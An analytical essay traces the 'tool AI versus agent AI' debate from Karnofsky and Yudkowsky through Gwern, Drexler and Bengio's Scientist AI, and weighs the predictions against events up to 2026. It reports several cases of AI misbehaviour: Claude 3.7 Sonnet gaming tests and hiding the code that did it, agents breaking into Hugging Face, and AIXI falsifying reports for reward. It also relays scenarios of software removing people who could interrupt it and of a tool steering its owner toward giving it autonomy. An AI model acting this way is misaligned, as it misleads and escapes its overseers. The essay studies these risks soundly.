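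Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. A program can work out exactly where any series of turns leads, yet researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by inventing new methods and writing new code. Yudkowsky argued that a planner would need to be able to do the same to outdo humanity at such problems, and that running the human method of prediction on faster hardware, as Karnofsky had proposed, would not be enough to give it that ability.

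Yudkowsky counted four parts of the design that Karnofsky had named without saying how they worked. The program had to understand what the user wanted, predict consequences, find a good plan without trying them all, and explain it. His list is a strong answer to Karnofsky's claim that only prediction lay beyond the technology of 2011. But it does not show that tools are dangerous, because A* also searches selectively and only returns a route. A commenter under the reply suggested that the danger might start with a system that does its own research and writes programs for internal experiments. Such a system would be far more effective than a chess program with a fixed search, and potentially far riskier.

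#### Explaining the plan

Yudkowsky then argued that people may be unable to evaluate the report. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape, so they can only reject the advice or take it on faith.

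Yudkowsky thought the obvious remedy, asking for plans that people can understand, would lead to other problems. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that he will die soon, unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient kills himself, so the disease is gone and the cure has cost nothing. The prediction comes true, but he dies so soon only because of the report. Yudkowsky added that if the AI scored how good the outcome was rather than how accurate its report was, it might tell people something false that led them to a high-scoring outcome.

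Karnofsky's definition rules out the cheapest-cure example as stated, because his tool scores the treatments and not the effect of its report on the patient. But it does not solve the Deep Blue problem, since a faithful summary of a billion moves may mean nothing to the player. A better explanation would have to suit the listener, and a program that chooses explanations by their effect on the listener is open to Yudkowsky's objection.

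#### What software usually does

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* also disputes Karnofsky's view of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought people overlook such software because they notice only the small part that interacts with them. He argued that human advice usually takes too many resources or adds too little to be worth waiting for.

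He was right about how software commonly runs. Karnofsky's more careful claim, that programmers *could* make nearly all software display its choices, may still be true, but people would not want to approve each change to an engine's fuel mixture.

Yudkowsky also thought it unreasonable to blame the institute for not having discussed tool AI. Prominent AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen it as the obvious solution, and the leading AI textbook's three and a half pages on AI risk did not mention it. A commenter replied that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, two other well-known figures in AI, both considered tool AI the most likely approach. This disagreement among experts largely excuses the institute for not discussing tool AI, but it has little bearing on whether tool AI would be safe.

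### The argument over AIXI

Karnofsky answered in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* with a test case. Yudkowsky had praised Marcus Hutter, the creator of AIXI, for specifying an AI in unambiguous mathematics. AIXI is a model of an ideal agent, and would need unlimited computing power. It considers every program q that could have produced the inputs it has received so far, and scores a policy, or rule for acting, by the rewards that those programs predict. In simplified form:

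score(policy) = sum over all such q of 2^(−length of q) × (total reward q predicts under that policy)

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI receives its reward as a number on one of its inputs.

Karnofsky proposed using a practical approximation of AIXI as a tool:

1. Compute the best policy.
2. Print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures that pursue no goal.
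3. Inspect it. If it looks destructive, change the program, for instance by changing what it maximises, and run it again.
4. Once a policy looks safe and desirable, carry it out by other means. Repeat all this until the program has earned enough trust to automate more of the work.

He claimed that this was better than developing a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because developers could learn from experiments.

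Yudkowsky replied that the procedure fails at the first step, because AIXI can only score its own inputs. If a health officer wanted to prevent malaria deaths, AIXI could maximise the number of prevented deaths in the reports it receives, but not the number of people who actually survive, and falsifying the reports might score best. The officer could not direct AIXI to the people instead, because each of its countless programs models the world in its own way and nobody knows what any part of those models stands for. Yudkowsky described a far simpler version of the problem as unsolved. In this version, a system tries to make gliders, which are moving patterns in a toy universe called the Game of Life, but has to work out for itself what its universe is made of. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to make the system pursue gliders instead of inputs that indicate gliders.

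He also doubted the printing step. He suggested that people explaining something may always be reasoning about what their listener will understand, even if it doesn't feel that way. They also need to know what the listener cares about. A plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music, and a program without the information that people value music might not mention the loss. The program also couldn't list every effect, because the list would never end.

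Karnofsky did not dispute the analysis of AIXI, and said he had chosen it for its precision and not as a promising design. But he thought programmers had solved similar problems many times. Google Maps has limited inputs and does not think as he does, yet it makes good predictions about real roads and displays them in a way he can follow. Developers build such programs, check the output and improve them, without first proving them safe. He asked why AGI should be different.

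Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, and that everyone in such debates has a favourite comparison. His own was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. The program combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it made a particular recommendation. He hoped to keep parts of a Friendly AI understandable, but expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty and possibly the point where his plans would fail. Karnofsky's intuition was that the Netflix developers had good ways of seeing why their program made its choices, though he had not looked into it.

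Karnofsky asked for cases in which developers had needed to prove a program safe before running it. A commenter named cryptographic software and the Space Shuttle's navigation. Another pointed out that encryption can fail even after 100 people have checked the proof, for instance because an attacker can work out the secret key by timing the computer's calculations. The exchange gives some support to both sides. Trial and error is a poor method when one failure can do great harm, but a proof holds only if its assumptions are true, which was part of Karnofsky's Objection 1.

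Yudkowsky wins the argument about AIXI. Karnofsky has the stronger case on how to develop AI in general, which he thinks should be done by experiment, since Yudkowsky never showed that theory alone could be enough. But Karnofsky's procedure depends on inspectors who can recognise a bad policy. If they keep changing the program until its output looks safe, they may arrive at a policy whose faults they cannot see. Yudkowsky had good reason to expect bad policies to become harder to recognise as programs grew more complex.

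### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By September 2016 Karnofsky was helping to lead the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of supporting work on AI risk. He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

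Karnofsky's most important changes of mind concerned the experts. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers ignored the institute because they had strong arguments against it. The tool argument was his best guess at what those arguments were, partly because friends in technical fields often found it intuitive. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

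Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though more carefully stated, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in aligning machines' values with people's. Karnofsky did not find the criticisms he saw compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make anything like the tool argument. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico finally convinced him that no academic field had real expertise in these risks.

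This is good evidence that Karnofsky had misread the experts' silence, but weak evidence against the tool argument. If AI researchers had hardly thought about the risks, it means little that they hadn't thought of his answer to those risks. He nevertheless concluded from their failure to use the argument that the distinction between tools and agents might not matter at all.

Karnofsky ranked his technical reasons lower, but they count more against the 2012 critique. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is trained to favour those that earn reward. He now thought this method might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. A system trained this way can go straight from a situation to an action, without producing a separate list of scored options for a programmer to display. This undermines his definition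 of a tool, which relied on being able to separate the options from the action.

He had also come to think that deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers, makes it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. In 2012 he had expected that people would be able to see a tool's reasoning clearly. If they can't, the people who are supposed to check its plans have much less information to judge them by. He had considered both problems possible at the time, but unlikely.

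Open Philanthropy's longer document attributes Karnofsky's change of mind to new evidence rather than a logical mistake. He thought his old views had been fairly coherent, and he allowed that his new ones might be just as flawed. He still saw some potential in tools but now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

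## Gwern's case that tools give way to agents, and the record up to 2026

The pseudonymous writer Gwern published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in September 2016, the same month Karnofsky announced that he had changed his mind. The essay responds to Karnofsky's May 2012 critique, which Gwern misdates to May 2013, and later additions cite work from as late as 2022. Yudkowsky's reply had mostly been about what it would take to build a safe tool. Gwern argued instead that people would stop using tools once agents were available, because agents would do more for their owners and be more intelligent.

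### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool takes 10 seconds to choose an action and a person takes another 10 to check it. Making the tool 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 seconds to 10.1, and then removing the person cuts it to 0.1.

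Removing the person would only have halved the time the original system took, but it makes the faster system about 100 times quicker. So the better a tool gets, the more its owner gains by letting it act. Gwern thought this gain could justify switching to an agent that was worse than the tool in other ways.

People may also come to add little to what a tool can do alone. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Speed and cost can outweigh the case for human control even where mistakes kill people. The Pentagon had promised to keep a person in the loop for drone strikes, but by 2019 it had begun to discuss, in white papers, autonomous weapons that people could only audit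 afterwards.

Gwern also questioned whether Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example, is a tool. Drivers follow its routes and change the traffic, their phones send the results back to Google, and Google presumably runs experiments to see which version people use most. Together, the company and its software act on the world and learn from what happens. A tool can therefore become part of an agent without anyone changing its last line from "report" to "execute". The route finder itself still has no goal, so Karnofsky's description of the program holds.

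The economic argument for agents is strongest where speed matters most, as in high-frequency trading. Gwern acknowledged that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the shift from tools to agents elsewhere. A hospital, for example, gains little by saving ten seconds per prescription if the skipped check would have caught a fatal dose.

### Learning by choosing

The other half of Gwern's case is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within one part in a thousand. If it is given answers for random points, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can pick each point, it can test the midpoint, discard half the line and repeat, which takes about ten answers, since 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results in which choosing examples reduces the number needed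 for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε).

Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, as a tool might. DeepMind then had it play against itself, and it improved from professional level to far above any human. In self-play it could try positions that never occurred in the human games. A program that learns only from experts can also fail badly against moves so poor that no expert would make them, since it has never seen the right response.

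*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* draws a different lesson from AlphaGo. It attributes the program's success to the rules of Go, which are a perfect model of a very small world and let a computer generate any number of practice games. On this view, a system with a good enough model of the real world could also generate its own practice material and would not have to act. AlphaGo never did anything outside a simulated board. But Karnofsky had pointed out in 2011 that nobody can simulate the whole world for an AGI to practise in, and Gwern's argument still largely holds where the simulation is poor. For example, a robot arm moving at random will almost never grip anything, so a data set of random movements has almost no successes to learn from.

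Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of a picture to spend its computation on and how long to keep computing, as well as its choice of training examples and of experiments in the outside world. Karnofsky's tool could make the internal choices and still only report its results, but Tallinn had expected trouble from those choices. Gwern quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about software that plans its own search for an answer and might begin by acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Gwern's examples make it less likely that the best predictor will be the fixed formula Karnofsky had in mind, even if it does nothing for its user but answer questions.

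Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so every tool is also a possible agent. If T is the set of tools, A the larger set of agents and V a measure of performance, then

the highest V in A ≥ the highest V in T

The inequality is correct, but it compares only the best agent with the best tool. Developers may not find the best agent, and Gwern notes that a real agent would need enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time to make up for the performance it loses while exploring. The proof also does not address safety. If V measures harm instead of performance, the same inequality implies that the worst agent is at least as harmful as the worst tool.

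Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool looking for the best use of its owner's resources would have to count itself among them, so its best plan for almost any goal might be to have the owner turn it into an agent. The plan would not need to be explicit about this, and might only involve having people consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

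### Two replies to Gwern

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the same institute, thought AI would develop as a collection of services, each performing a task such as translation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that one of these services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general intelligence could. Agents would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

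Drexler also had an answer to the bottleneck. He thought people could guide and monitor a process from outside instead of taking part in every step, and that this need not slow down basic AI research. In the earlier illustration, a person who checks one decision in every thousand raises the average time per decision from 0.1 to 0.11 seconds, so the owner keeps some oversight and loses little speed. But the machine carries out the other 999 decisions without asking anyone, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Drexler's point is a good reason to think that oversight can survive competition, but it gives little reason to think that tools can.

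The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to the argument about intelligence. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compared a language model to a forklift, which makes its driver stronger than any weightlifter but has no aims of its own. In the comments, he said that 99.9% of the computation used to train a model like GPT-3.5 goes to predicting how a text continues, with only light further training to make it a useful chatbot. He argued that a model cannot learn from trillions of steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. He accepted that people would build useful agents on top of such models.

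Barak's figure describes the models of 2023, and developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. Even for 2023, it shows only where the models' intelligence came from. A commenter replied that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition gives people a reason to do it. The commenter cited AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next step towards a goal and carries it out. Tallinn had described the same arrangement in 2011 as his "master" program.

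### What happened to the predictions

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was closer to Karnofsky's prediction function than anything that had existed in 2011, although it predicted text and not the results of actions. Gwern had thought the worry that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating one. By 2021 Gwern was comparing agency to a security flaw, in that both appear by default in any sufficiently capable system and are hard to keep out.

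An April 2023 LessWrong post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked who had been right. One commenter credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were turning their predictors into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense. In 2017 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had used the example of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to give a machine a goal that it won't pursue until the room floods. The commenter expected that a robot running a language model would fill the cauldron without flooding the room. Karnofsky was largely right to assume that his program would understand what its user wanted about as well as a person would.

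By 2026 agents were working on far longer problems. About 10,000 of them took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). That is roughly a century of work for a single agent. If each agent had asked a person for approval once an hour, at ten seconds a time, the checks would have taken one person over 100 days without a break. About 28 people on duty around the clock could have kept up, so occasional human approval would have been practical, but approval of every step would not have been.

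This case is awkward for both sides of the 2011 argument. The agents produced a proof, which a computer could check and which changes nothing until somebody uses it. To someone who saw only the proof, the system would look like Karnofsky's tool. But it found the answer by running thousands of agents for days, and Tallinn had asked what an oracle would do while working on this kind of hard mathematical question.

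In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes this real example of harm done in the course of a task. The agents could already act on other computers, so the incident does not test Karnofsky's design, in which the program could only display a result. But it shows that Tallinn was right to ask what confines a capable system to its own machine.

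Tallinn's expectations about AI improving AI have held up better than Karnofsky's. Tallinn predicted that software teams would use an unfinished AGI as a programmer, while Karnofsky expected an owner to want weapons and medical advances first. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have little to check the estimate against. A doubled pace is also far from a hard takeoff, since people had time to measure it and discuss what to do.

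METR's estimate fits Drexler's prediction that automated research would speed up AI development. It fits less well with the account of his views in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), in which human researchers would still have to apply what the services discovered. *Book Review* also says that automating all of AI research would not be "anybody's first choice", but leading companies now treat it as a goal.

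Karnofsky's hope that people would be able to see how a tool reached its results has fared worst. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside its models, was giving up fully explaining them as its main aim because this had proved so difficult. The team has had more success with methods that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these methods in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

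Checking only the output has problems too. Gwern notes that when OpenAI used human ratings to train GPT-3 and GPT-4, the raters easily fell for fluent but wrong answers. A user who cannot see the reasoning and is easily persuaded by the summary is a poor substitute for the careful driver Karnofsky imagined rejecting a bad route.

### Tools in the current debate

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot make an AI a docile tool just by wanting to, because they grow AIs by training rather than designing them part by part. Their examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Users reported that it also hid the code that did this. Training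 had rewarded this behaviour, although nobody had asked for it.

They add that the companies want agents anyway, because customers and investors do. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers boasted of using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also rejects the idea that AI is "just a tool". In Import AI's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he calls it "a real and mysterious creature". The description is striking from someone whose company sells AI, but it is a metaphor and offers little argument.

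The Claude example is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody specified, as Tallinn suggested in 2011. It is weaker evidence about a system that is never rewarded for getting things done. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build such a system, which he calls "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that introduced it, divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals, and argues that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and very little ability to act.

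In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described how its training would work. The developers first rewrite the training text to separate facts from things people have said. If someone writes that they would do anything to stay alive, the system receives a record that a person wrote this. It learns to explain the statement, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to produce similar ones. The developers then train the system on this fixed data, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles any searches or other actions. It also withholds an answer if the system predicts that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much.

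Their main safety result has a simple form:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 50, the probability would be at most 1 in 20,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both quantities to be small, but their argument is theoretical, and they describe what rewriting the data must achieve without providing a finished method. They also acknowledge that the network might contain information that it cannot put into words and that its explanations would therefore omit.

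Scientist AI is narrower than Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI", which was a planner. Bengio's system takes a question and returns a probability, so anyone who wants a plan has to write other code to search for one. The proposal also covers the prediction function in more detail than Karnofsky did, since it specifies how people would train the predictor and why that training should not give it goals. But even the leading advocates of a machine without goals expect people to want one that acts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system, describes agents built around the predictor as a direction of the nonprofit's current research, and the guarantee for the predictor does not cover those agents.

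Tallinn is among LawZero's early donors, according to Particle News' *Yoshua Bengio Launches LawZero to Build Non-Agentic Scientist AI*. This is consistent with what he said in 2011. He thought a safe oracle was possible but doubted that it would come first or that people would leave it alone, and both doubts are reasons to fund work on it.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants society to resist the pressure to build agents. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised March 2025), he proposes to "close the gates" to AGI and build other kinds of AI instead. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would ban building it until its makers can guarantee that it is secure. In a later interview, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he argues for tools built for particular purposes, with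 legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation to keep them under human control.

Karnofsky's tool would fit awkwardly under these rules. It would be as general and intelligent as any AGI but have almost no autonomy, so it would lack one of the three properties, yet its owner could add autonomy by changing a single line of code. Aguirre's preference for tools with a particular purpose avoids this problem, because a program that can only plan drug trials does not become an AGI when someone connects it to a laboratory. Karnofsky had expected developers to build tools by default. Aguirre proposes rules because he thinks companies are moving away from tools, and events since 2020 support him and Gwern on that point.
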